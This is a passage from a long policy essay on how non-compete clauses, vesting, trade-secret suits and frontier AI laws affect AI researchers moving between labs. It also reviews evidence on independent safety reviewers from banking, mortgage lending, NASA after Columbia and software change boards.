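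Garden leave is better for the researcher than an unpaid non-compete period, but the two have much the same effect on a rival lab and on what the researcher knows. After a year away, somebody who tuned Gemini's training will still know a lot about how a large lab works but little about which experiments matter now.

In September 2026, Koopman (2026) reported in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* that leading technology founders in Britain had called for the restrictions to be scrapped. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Inherent Labs, an AI startup founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter signed by 20 founders. The signatories wanted an end to non-compete clauses, long notice periods and garden leave.

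The government responded quickly. On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said some companies had gone "too far" (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). He promised legislation so that non-compete clauses would no longer be a "drag on innovation" (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). The Budget later that month gave employers little more detail, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

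The Department for Business and Trade has set out several options for reforming non-compete clauses, including a complete ban, a ban below a salary threshold, and a limit on length, such as three months. The previous government announced a three-month limit in 2023 but never introduced it. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), favours a ban for lower earners and a time limit for everyone else. Under that plan, DeepMind could still restrict its best-paid researchers, but for less time.

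Even a complete ban on non-competes might change little. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to use more garden leave instead, and City lawyers have apparently prepared for this. A lab that now imposes six months of paid notice followed by a six-month non-compete could replace both with a twelve-month notice period. InternetUA reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will also look at long notice periods.

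### What happened when the law changed

Much of the argument about non-compete clauses began with Silicon Valley. In a 1999 article, *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, the law professor Ronald Gilson asked why it had pulled ahead of Route 128, the technology corridor around Boston. He argued that because California, unlike Massachusetts, didn't enforce non-compete clauses, its employers couldn't stop engineers from carrying know-how from firm to firm, and eventually accepted it. An earlier explanation had credited a Californian culture of changing jobs and sharing ideas, but Gilson thought that culture grew out of the law.

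This is plausible, but two regions differ in many ways besides their contract law. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) looked for the effect by using a monthly government survey to compare how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers from month to month in different American cities. Those in Silicon Valley moved about 40% more often than the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often, which suggests that state law contributed.

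But outside computing, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, although the same law covered them. Section 16600 seems to allow job-hopping where workers already have reasons to move, and AI researchers have many.

Michigan's repeal of its ban on non-compete clauses was closer to an experiment. The state had banned them since 1905. In 1985 legislators passed an antitrust reform that repealed the old statute, apparently without noticing that this also ended the ban. Because they weren't reacting to the job market, a later shift in how often people changed jobs was more likely to come from the law itself.

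*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to track inventors' job changes. An inventor named on one company's patent and later on another's had probably changed jobs. The study compared Michigan before and after 1985, when the state dropped its ban on non-compete agreements, with states that kept theirs. Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states. It fell roughly twice as much for inventors who specialised in a narrow field or had skills that were mainly useful to their current employer.

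Patents are an imperfect way to track careers because they don't record the move of an inventor who never patents again. A study of the opposite legal change reached a similar conclusion, though. Hawaii banned non-compete clauses for technology workers in 2015, and *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used employers' payroll records to study the effect. Mobility rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

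These effects are fairly small. On the earlier estimate, a lab of 1,000 researchers might lose about 25 a year to less cautious labs. An 8% reduction would keep two of them, and a 16% reduction would keep four. The Michigan figure is an average over all inventors, including many who had never signed a non-compete clause, so the effect on a researcher who faces a year's wait is probably larger. Still, a researcher who badly wants to leave can wait a year, and a rich enough rival can pay them to wait.

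### Whether restrictions push out the best people

Inventors can also escape a non-compete clause by moving to a state that doesn't enforce it. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) compared moves from Michigan to states that enforced the clauses with moves to states that did not. After 1985, Michigan's inventors became more likely to leave for states that did not enforce them. The effect was stronger among inventors with more collaborators and more frequently cited patents.

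Balasubramanian and colleagues found a similar pattern in job records from 30 states. In states that enforced non-compete clauses more strictly, technology workers changed jobs less often but were more likely to leave the state.

Legal restrictions on leaving mostly hold researchers with few other options, while the stars a lab most wants to keep have the money and reputation to go elsewhere. The restrictions may also deter people from joining. A new PhD graduate choosing between London and San Francisco can see that only the San Francisco job will be easy to leave.

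An engineer in Detroit, however, could take a job in another state without a visa. A Londoner who wants to work in San Francisco usually needs one, and may have to move a family. California law bars employers from enforcing foreign non-compete clauses, but an English judge doesn't have to follow it, and a researcher with a house in London might not want to risk being sued there. So restrictions in Britain may hold people better than they did in Michigan.

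These clauses haven't kept enough researchers to protect DeepMind's position. Its share of research and engineering hires in Europe fell by more than half in three years, Nolan reported, while the clauses were in use. Former staff have also founded companies in London. David Silver started one of them, Ineffable Intelligence, after nearly 13 years at DeepMind, and it is now valued at $5.1 billion. DeepMind might have lost even more people without the clauses, but nobody has published that comparison.

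The Department for Business and Trade expects that some employers would respond to a ban on non-compete clauses by sharing less information among their own staff. At an AI lab, that could easily hurt reviewers, who need to see test results and training methods from many teams. A lab worried about losing employees to competitors may limit what its reviewers can see.

### Binding the cautious along with the reckless

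A non-compete clause applies to anyone who wants to work for a competitor, whatever their reason. If a court had enforced a two-year non-compete clause against the founders who left OpenAI at the end of 2020, Anthropic could not have started until 2023. A twelve-month clause would have kept Jan Leike, who went from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024, from starting there until the following spring.

Cases like these may be the majority. Nearly twice as many of DeepMind's recent leavers went to labs with higher safety scores as went to Meta, so a non-compete clause that reduced all these moves by the same proportion would mostly block moves to more cautious labs. The scores are rough and many destinations are unknown, but there is no sign that non-compete clauses mainly stop moves to less cautious labs.

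A lab could try a narrower noncompete clause that exempts safety researchers, or that bars moves only to companies with weaker published safeguards. California would void this too. Elsewhere, a judge would have to decide whether one lab was more careful than another, which even experts find hard, and the lab that wrote the clause would have an interest in calling every rival reckless. Safety staff may already be free to join a testing organisation such as METR, since it doesn't sell AI models. But a careful researcher who builds models and wants to work for a more careful lab would also need an exemption.

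The clauses also weaken people who stay. By Hirschman's reasoning, a researcher who can join a competitor tomorrow has more influence when complaining than one who would have to wait a year. This applies both to engineers who want faster releases and to reviewers who want slower ones. OpenAI's staff could threaten to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft in 2023 partly because California law let them start there immediately.

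Some contracts go further and restrict what people can say after leaving. In November 2026, DeepMind staff challenged a clause that barred them for life from criticising the company, warning that it could silence concerns about AI safety. Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). British law already voids contract terms that stop workers from making disclosures its whistleblowing rules protect. But those rules cover only certain kinds of wrongdoing and danger, reported in certain ways, and an employee who thinks a lab is training models too quickly may not be sure they qualify. Clauses like DeepMind's mostly discourage people who leave to warn others, and do nothing to keep a builder from joining a less cautious lab.

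### Shares that arrive later

Labs in California can't forbid employees to leave, so they pay them to stay. They usually do this through vesting, in which employees earn shares gradually and lose any unvested shares when they resign.

Suppose a lab promises a researcher $4 million in shares over four years, with nothing in the first twelve months. After eighteen months the researcher has received $1.5 million and would give up $2.5 million by leaving. If the share price has tripled since the grant, the amount at risk is $7.5 million, and a rival has to offer about that much to replace it. Vesting therefore holds people best at the company whose value is growing fastest, whether or not that company is careful. It also works much less well once a rival has as much money to spend as Meta did in 2025.

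Employers can make vesting work more like a non-compete clause by taking shares only from people who join a competitor. Washington's new law forbids this. According to Parsons Behle, it covers agreements that make someone return or forfeit pay or benefits because they took other lawful work. Ordinary vesting probably remains legal, since an employee who retires loses the same unvested shares as one who joins OpenAI.

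Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised, said it had never taken anyone's vested shares, and released former employees from the promise. A cautious researcher facing similar terms at another lab might still sign rather than risk losing the shares.

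### Suing over secrets

Labs can also sue when a departing employee takes confidential information. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, the hardware startup io Products that OpenAI had bought, and two former Apple employees. The employees are Chang Liu, an engineer, and Tang Yew Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, according to South China Morning Post's *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple alleges a coordinated scheme to use its secrets to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*.

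Apple alleges that one former employee kept a company laptop and used a fault in its login system to download dozens of confidential hardware files, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026). Axios reported that Apple also accuses OpenAI of using Apple's internal codenames to get information out of job applicants. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple has sued two of them.

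One worry about departures is that a researcher will take a lab's unpublished results to a rival with fewer checks. A trade-secret suit like Apple's addresses this better than a non-compete clause does, because it targets the use of those results and leaves the researcher free to work elsewhere, including at a more cautious lab. It is much less effective at protecting what people remember. Californian courts won't bar someone from a job on the theory that they will inevitably use their old employer's secrets, so Apple has to show that somebody actually took or used its secrets.

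Trade-secret suits are also slow. AI labs replace their models several times before a typical case reaches trial, and by then the rival has already used whatever the departing researcher brought. The threat of a suit may have more effect than the suit itself, by making departing researchers careful about what they copy. It may also make whistleblowers too careful. US law protects people who give trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but it doesn't give the same protection to a researcher who tells a journalist that a safety test was badly designed.

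### Why labs can't agree not to hire each other's staff

Cautious labs might want to promise each other not to recruit builders who quit over a safety review. Competition law treats such a promise as an agreement to hold down wages, and good motives are unlikely to excuse it.

Silicon Valley companies have agreed not to approach one another's employees about jobs, for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued six companies, including Apple, Google and Intel, over these agreements, and the companies settled and ended them. Engineers then brought their own case, and in 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay them $415 million. In 2025 the European Commission likewise fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, partly for agreeing not to hire from each other.

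Even if labs could legally agree not to hire each other's staff, the agreement would be useless unless less cautious labs joined, and they gain the most from staying out. If only the cautious labs joined, a frustrated researcher who wanted to move could go only to a less cautious one.

### Laws that follow the builder to the next lab

A government could regulate the labs instead of restricting builders' moves between them. If reviewers at every lab had to ask for the same tests, a builder would gain less by leaving and would do less harm at the new lab. In the earlier two-lab example, about 23 departures cancelled the benefit of review when harm at the fast lab was 2 units per researcher. Cutting that harm to 1.2 units raised the number of departures needed to 60.

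By the end of 2026, three US states and the European Union had passed laws that, to some extent, hold researchers or make their leaving matter less. The New York details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois details from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Dates | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
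| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties similar to California's and New York's, plus an independent audit every year |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft |

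California's law requires the largest developers to describe how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards they use and how they make sure staff follow the rules. They also have to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

SB 53 still lets labs write their own limits. It doesn't set a level of risk at which a release becomes illegal, so a careless lab can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. A lab with a strong framework can also weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have set a minimum standard for every lab in the state by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.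 Lawmakers amended the act in 2026 to remove the ban before it could take effect.

Illinois's audits should at least make it harder for a lab to publish one thing and do another. They will do less to narrow the differences between labs if auditors only compare each company's behaviour with its own framework, because a lab that promises little can easily comply. They also won't start until 2028, a long time for an industry that releases several generations of models a year.

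Europe comes closest to regulating the decision itself. The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that carry "systemic risk", and companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to define in advance which risks are acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that standard. They also agree to assign different people to own a risk, oversee it and check that the controls work, much like the three lines of defence. In most cases they must also use outside evaluators.

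Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, then the main destination for researchers leaving more cautious labs, refused to sign any of it. The AI Act still applies to Meta, but the company has to show that it complies in another way, and outsiders can't hold it to the code's more detailed promises.

The penalties also differ widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for the full set of duties in both states, takes in $1 million roughly every 18 hours. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with $10 billion in revenue risks a fine of up to $300 million. A fine that large is much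 more likely to affect how a chief executive weighs a three-month delay.

### Where a builder could still find fewer checks

The revenue threshold in the American laws leaves out the companies that unhappy builders are most likely to start, because a new lab has no revenue. SB 53 puts lighter duties on smaller developers that train very large models, such as publishing basic information about each new model and reporting incidents. A startup that adapts somebody else's open model would usually escape even these duties. The EU's rules for systemic risk depend mainly on how much computing went into the model, so they can cover a company with little revenue and a powerful model, provided it offers the model in Europe.

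These laws also focus on catastrophes. The threshold in California's SB 53 is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had founded Character.AI in 2026, SB 53 would not have required the company to notice that a 14-year-old was writing about suicide. A separate California law, SB 243, has covered companion chatbots since January 2026, but that was too late to help the families who sued, and most states have no similar law.

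Michigan's inventors moved to states that didn't enforce non-compete clauses, and a builder who dislikes safety law could likewise look for a country without it. Moving would be hard because a lab also needs chips, money and colleagues, and most of those are in places that regulate AI or are starting to. A more immediate danger is that the American laws could disappear. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them all.

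None of the three state laws requires a lab to have reviewers whose job is to object, or gives any reviewer a veto. SB 53's whistleblower protections help reviewers because they cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and bar contracts that stop these employees from warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger. A builder such as Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training, would probably have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. This gap is strange because the people who train a model are often the first to see it do something alarming.

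## What separate reviewers achieved in banking, spaceflight and software

US law has required large banks to appoint people to oversee risk since the 2010s, a requirement the AI laws lack. NASA rebuilt its safety checks after it lost a space shuttle in 2003, and many software companies send changes to an outside board for approval. These fields have longer records than AI, and banking also has some evidence on whether strict rules drive people away.

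### Stronger risk managers at American banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked why some American banks did much better than others in the 2008 crisis. They used public filings to score the risk management of 72 listed bank holding companies for each year from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

The score combines six facts. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average bank's committee. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the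 single weighted sum that best captures how the six vary together.

This measures the status of risk managers, not what they did, but their status varied a lot. Across all years, banks had a chief risk officer 81% of the time, but that person was among the five best paid only 21% of the time.

Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average was 4.7%. Over 1995–2010, a bank whose score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average bank and one that outscores five-sixths of the others) had 5 to 13% less tail risk the next year. In 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

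Some of the other results are weaker. High-scoring banks seemed to hold fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities, but the link disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more carefully for bank size. In normal years, shareholders earned no more from banks with strong risk managers, so an executive who looked only at the share price would have had little reason to value those managers until the crisis.

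Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk managers, in which case the managers may not be what lowers the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this. Banks that had done badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they didn't strengthen it any more than other banks did.

To rule out permanent differences in culture, the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. Tail risk was lower in the years after a bank had strengthened its risk management. But executives who have just had a scare might hire a powerful risk officer and sell the bank's riskiest assets at the same time. So the researchers also predicted each bank's risk-management score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, since those banks' decisions shouldn't depend on this bank's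 appetite for risk. Higher predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk.

That is a reasonable test, but banks of similar size tend to be in similar businesses and answer to the same regulators, so something else could have changed at all of them at once. Ellul and Yerramilli think that both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

### When the law made banks appoint them

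The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides a cleaner test because it forced reviewers on banks that hadn't chosen them. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises a study that compared banks the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis, using five measures of risk. The new roles were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the versions, which is no more than chance would produce, and with significantly higher risk in 14%, while the rest showed no clear effect.

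An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), found that banks became less risky after the law passed, but not because of the new committees and officers. Comparing only the years before and after the law would have made them look responsible.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no fall in risk at banks that the law forced to set up a risk committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially if its members knew a lot about risk. Interviews suggested that the committees did more than approve whatever managers proposed, but that tasks required by regulators limited how much monitoring they could do.

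A bank can appoint a chief risk officer without wanting to listen to them. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had one, but a year later fewer than half had that officer among their five highest-paid executives. A law requiring every AI lab to appoint a head of safety review could easily have the same result.

### Mortgage reviewers who were meant to disagree

The closest test of adversarial review comes from one large European bank. Its loan officers earned more for lending more, while its risk managers got a fixed salary and took the blame if too many borrowers defaulted. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) studied 76,372 mortgage applications to the bank between 2008 and 2011 to see whether setting these two groups against each other worked, as Dewatripont and Tirole's theory of advocates predicts.

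The bank's computer rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and compared the loan with the value of the home. Loan officers could approve safer applications alone, but riskier ones, about 11% of the total, also needed a risk manager's approval. In May 2009 the bank tightened the rule, so that a loan worth 90 to 100% of the home's value needed a risk manager's approval if the applicant was rated 6 or worse.

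After the change, applicants rated 5 defaulted within two years 4.36% of the time. Those rated 6, a slightly riskier rating, defaulted only 2.54% of the time. There was no such drop between the two ratings before the change. Allowing for the general trend across ratings, Berg estimates that review cut the odds of default by about two-thirds. Comparing loans before and after May 2009 gives a cut of nearly 60%.

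Loan officers had a reason to adjust an applicant's figures to avoid review. Berg had both the figures they first entered and the final ones, and correcting for the changes lowered the estimated benefit only slightly, from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9.

The risk managers did this while accepting about 80% of the applications they saw. If rejecting the other 20% was enough to cut the default rate from 5% to 2.5%, then 15% of the rejected loans would have defaulted, because 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 5%. The bank's profit margin was about 1% a year, so it was probably right to reject them.

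Some of the benefit may have come from loan officers who didn't bother to submit weak cases. In a 2014 talk, Berg compared risk managers to the Catholic Church's original devil's advocate, who argued against making someone a saint. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, but the advocate's presence was enough to make the candidate's supporters behave.

The study is strong evidence that a second person with different incentives can prevent many bad decisions. It is weaker evidence that this person has to be an opponent, because the bank had no neutral reviewers for comparison. The benefit was just as large when the loan officer was experienced, so it probably didn't come from risk managers knowing the job better. But any careful second reader might have caught some of the same problems.

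These reviewers were also only mildly adversarial. They earned nothing extra for rejecting an application and were expected to accept a reasonable share. Each loan officer always dealt with the same risk manager, by phone and email, and usually had an answer within a day or two. Builders who complain about review at AI labs are generally complaining about a slower process.

### Whether strict rules drove bankers out

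Researchers don't seem to have compared how many traders leave banks with strong risk managers and how many leave banks with weak ones. The best figures concern stock analysts, who publish opinions on whether a company's shares are worth buying. In the early 2000s, US regulators made investment banks separate their analysts from the bankers who sold services to the same companies, and barred those bankers from influencing the analysts' pay.

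A study by Guan, Li, Lu and Wong, summarised by the Cato Institute, found that the share of star analysts leaving investment banks' research departments rose from 5.1% before the reforms to 11.8% after. Stars were more likely to leave than other analysts. Of those who left, 31.1% went to hedge funds and other private investment firms, up from 24.1%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all star analysts who made that move, which roughly tripled from 1.2% to 3.7%.

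A rule meant to make analysts more honest led some of the best to leave the banks, and the market had reacted more to the departed stars' research than to their replacements'. This seems to fit the departure argument, but the study attributes the departures to lower pay. At one big bank, the median analyst's bonus fell from about $940,000 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005. Analysts covering industries that brought in more banking revenue were more likely to leave, while departures did not increase at firms with little or no investment banking business. A lab that added strict review without changing pay might therefore lose far fewer people, although a lab that tied bonuses to launches and then delayed them would be closer to the analysts' case.

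Traders also left large banks after the Volcker Rule, the part of Dodd-Frank that barred banks from trading for their own profit. *Born after the Volcker Rule* (Bowe et al., 2023) notes that some moved to hedge funds, often launching their own. Quartz's *More freewheeling traders are leaving the big banks* reported that those leaving as banks became more conservative included a Morgan Stanley trader known for taking aggressive risks. However, the rule banned their work outright, which is a much stronger reason to leave than having to wait for a reviewer. By 2017 more hedge funds were closing than opening, and Gulf Times' *Traders who left banks for hedge funds heading back* (2017) followed several who had returned to banks.

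In 2005 John Costas resigned as head of investment banking at the Swiss bank UBS to set up Dillon Read Capital Management, a hedge fund inside UBS that would invest the bank's money and its clients'. According to GlobalCapital's *Internal fund experiment blows up in UBS IB's face*, UBS wanted to keep star traders who might otherwise start their own funds, while managing their risks with a bank's discipline.

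UBS's experience with the fund shows that giving way to people who might leave can be expensive. The fund's strategies account for about 22% of the $42.8 billion that UBS wrote off in the subprime mortgage crisis, or roughly $9.4 billion, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). The fund also did indirect damage. Investment bank staff increasingly felt that UBS had gone too far to accommodate the fund's promoters. The investment bank expanded to rebuild skills it had lost to the fund, and closing the fund in 2007 took up senior managers' time when they could still have cut the bank's exposure to mortgages.

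UBS's controls had also failed in a different way. Although managers had repeatedly refused the investment bank's requests for higher risk limits, UBS's largest losses came from mortgage securities with the top credit rating, which almost everyone at the bank thought were safe. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no sign that risk staff had seen the danger and kept quiet. The people who bought the securities had relied on the supposed strength of the bank's risk controls, so having reviewers may have made them less careful.

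### The safety staff who said nothing about Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles many times before without causing a disaster, and NASA had got used to it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The stated mission of NASA's safety staff was to provide "checks and balances", but the board found that they did not speak up through the shuttle programme's safety processes, and that people throughout the organisation accepted the foam problem without enough engineering justification. Safety staff had little independence because the programme paid for much of the work that was supposed to check it.

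While Columbia was in orbit, some worried engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area, but managers didn't obtain them. The engineers' jobs were more like those of builders at an AI lab than those of reviewers, so a lab that relies on official reviewers to raise every alarm could miss warnings from the people who know most.

The board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver, meaning permission to fly without meeting one of them. A manager who wanted to launch with a known fault would then need approval from someone who had no launch date to meet. Warwick, in FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." In its executive summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the board also recommended an independent safety organisation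 with authority over every level of safety oversight.

NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who passed it on to named specialists outside the programmes. Within a couple of years, NASA had moved much of the authority to engineering departments at its field centres and set up similar authorities for safety and for astronauts' health. The engineers often work closely with the programmes they check, but they answer to a separate chain of managers. If they disagree with a programme manager, the dispute goes up both chains, to the head of NASA if necessary. At OpenAI, by contrast, research and safety staff report to the same executive.

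It's hard to say how much this helped. The shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005, after an outside group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 pre-flight recommendations, according to BTW Media. Discovery's tank then shed another large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flights again to redesign the tank, which it might not have done before the Columbia accident.

The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing a crew. But it had lost two in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is (111/113)²², or about 67%. NASA could well have had the same record if it had changed nothing.

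### Outside approval of software changes

In many companies, a programmer who wants to change a live system needs approval from a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team. DORA, a research group now part of Google, studies how companies build and run software. Its *Streamlining change approval* concludes that this kind of approval slows teams down, and finds no evidence that more formal outside review is linked to fewer failed changes.

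Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* traces the finding to the annual State of DevOps surveys from 2014 to 2017, which together drew more than 23,000 responses. People who worked on software reported how often their team released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures and what share of changes went wrong. They also reported whether their company required outside approval for every change, required it only for risky ones, relied on colleagues in the team to approve changes, or had no approval process.

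The 2018 book *Accelerate* reported that teams that needed outside approval released less often and took longer to get changes to users and to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. The book calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

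A survey can't establish that much. People answered from memory, and those who volunteer for a survey about modern software methods may not be typical. More importantly, companies don't appoint these boards at random. Octopus Deploy notes that some introduce them after a series of failures, so the boards may be overseeing the most fragile systems.

Suppose fragile systems fail in 30% of changes without a board and 20% with one, while sturdier systems fail in 20% without a board. If only the fragile systems have boards, a survey will show a 20% failure rate in both groups and no correlation between boards and failures, even though the boards prevented a third of the failures the fragile systems would otherwise have had. It is easier to believe that boards slow delivery, since waiting for a meeting takes time, but banks and hospitals may also release slowly for other reasons.

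Other evidence does suggest that many boards achieve little. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a study by Britain's financial regulator of about a million changes. Boards approved more than 90% of the major ones, and at some firms they rejected no changes in 2019. Reviewers can approve most requests and still be useful, as Berg's risk managers did a lot of good while approving 80%. But a board that rejects nothing in a year probably isn't deterring much either.

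Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that good change management in general correlated with more reliable systems, and this was one of the strongest correlations in its research. Sending every change, however minor, to a board had no such link. This is also survey evidence, but it suggests that the problem is reviewing everything the same way rather than review itself.

### What the useful reviewers had in common

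The table compares what reviewers could do in each case. The results are not equally reliable, because only the mortgage study and the Dodd-Frank studies come close to isolating the effect of review.

| Reviewers | Power | Knowledge of the work | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong risk managers at US banks | Senior and well paid | Not measured, apart from directors' experience in finance | Not measured | Less tail risk and fewer bad loans |
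| Risk committees required by Dodd-Frank | Set by law | Varied | Not measured | No clear effect |
| Mortgage risk managers | Veto over riskier loans | Saw every document, but never met the borrower | One or two days | Defaults more than halved |
| Columbia's safety staff | Weak, and dependent on the programme | Part of the programme | Silent | Did not challenge the foam problem |
| Outside software boards | Had to approve changes | Outside the team | Slow | No clear fall in failed changes |

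Independence seems to help, but reviewers also need to understand the work. NASA's safety staff had too little independence before the Columbia accident. Boards that approve software changes are independent but may not understand what they approve. NASA later tried to get both by using engineers who knew the work but reported to a different boss.

The effect of a reviewer's seniority is harder to judge. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the components of their score, higher pay for the chief risk officer was associated mainly with higher profits in the crisis, while a better risk committee was associated with lower tail risk and fewer bad loans. Within the same bank over time, neither alone was clearly linked to tail risk. Reducing risk may require both a well-paid reviewer who reports bad news and a board that listens.

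The mortgage bank was probably fast largely because it was selective about what it reviewed. Risk managers saw about one application in nine, so they had time to read each one properly and answer quickly. AI labs could copy this by putting small updates through automatic tests and saving their reviewers for models with new abilities.

None of these studies measured hostility between reviewers and the people they checked. The mortgage bank gave the two sides opposing goals, but nothing suggests they disliked each other, and working with the same person every time may have helped them stay civil. Berg also cites experiments in which people made less effort when they felt someone was monitoring them to control them. So there is decent evidence for giving reviewers different goals from builders, but no evidence that hostility between them helps.

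### How AI labs differ

Berg's bank could check its reviewers' judgement because it knew within two years whether each borrower had defaulted, and it had tens of thousands of applications to learn from. Catastrophes are too rare for an AI lab to do the same, so it can't easily tell a good reviewer from a lucky one. NASA had the same problem with foam strikes, which seemed less dangerous each time a shuttle returned safely. Labs get quicker feedback on common harms such as fraud and hacking, so the mortgage evidence applies better there.

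AI researchers can also leave more easily than a NASA engineer who disliked the agency's safety rules in 2005, when hardly any other American employer was building crewed spacecraft. Several rich AI companies compete for researchers, and the star analysts showed that people with good alternatives can leave quickly when a reform cuts their pay. None of the successful reviewers described here faced much risk of driving people to a competitor.

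The most important difference may be who bears the losses. The mortgage bank kept every loan on its books, so its executives had a good financial reason to support a risk manager who rejected bad loans. Lenders that sold their loans to investors had less reason to do so. AI labs are more like those lenders, because most victims of a catastrophe would be outside the labs.
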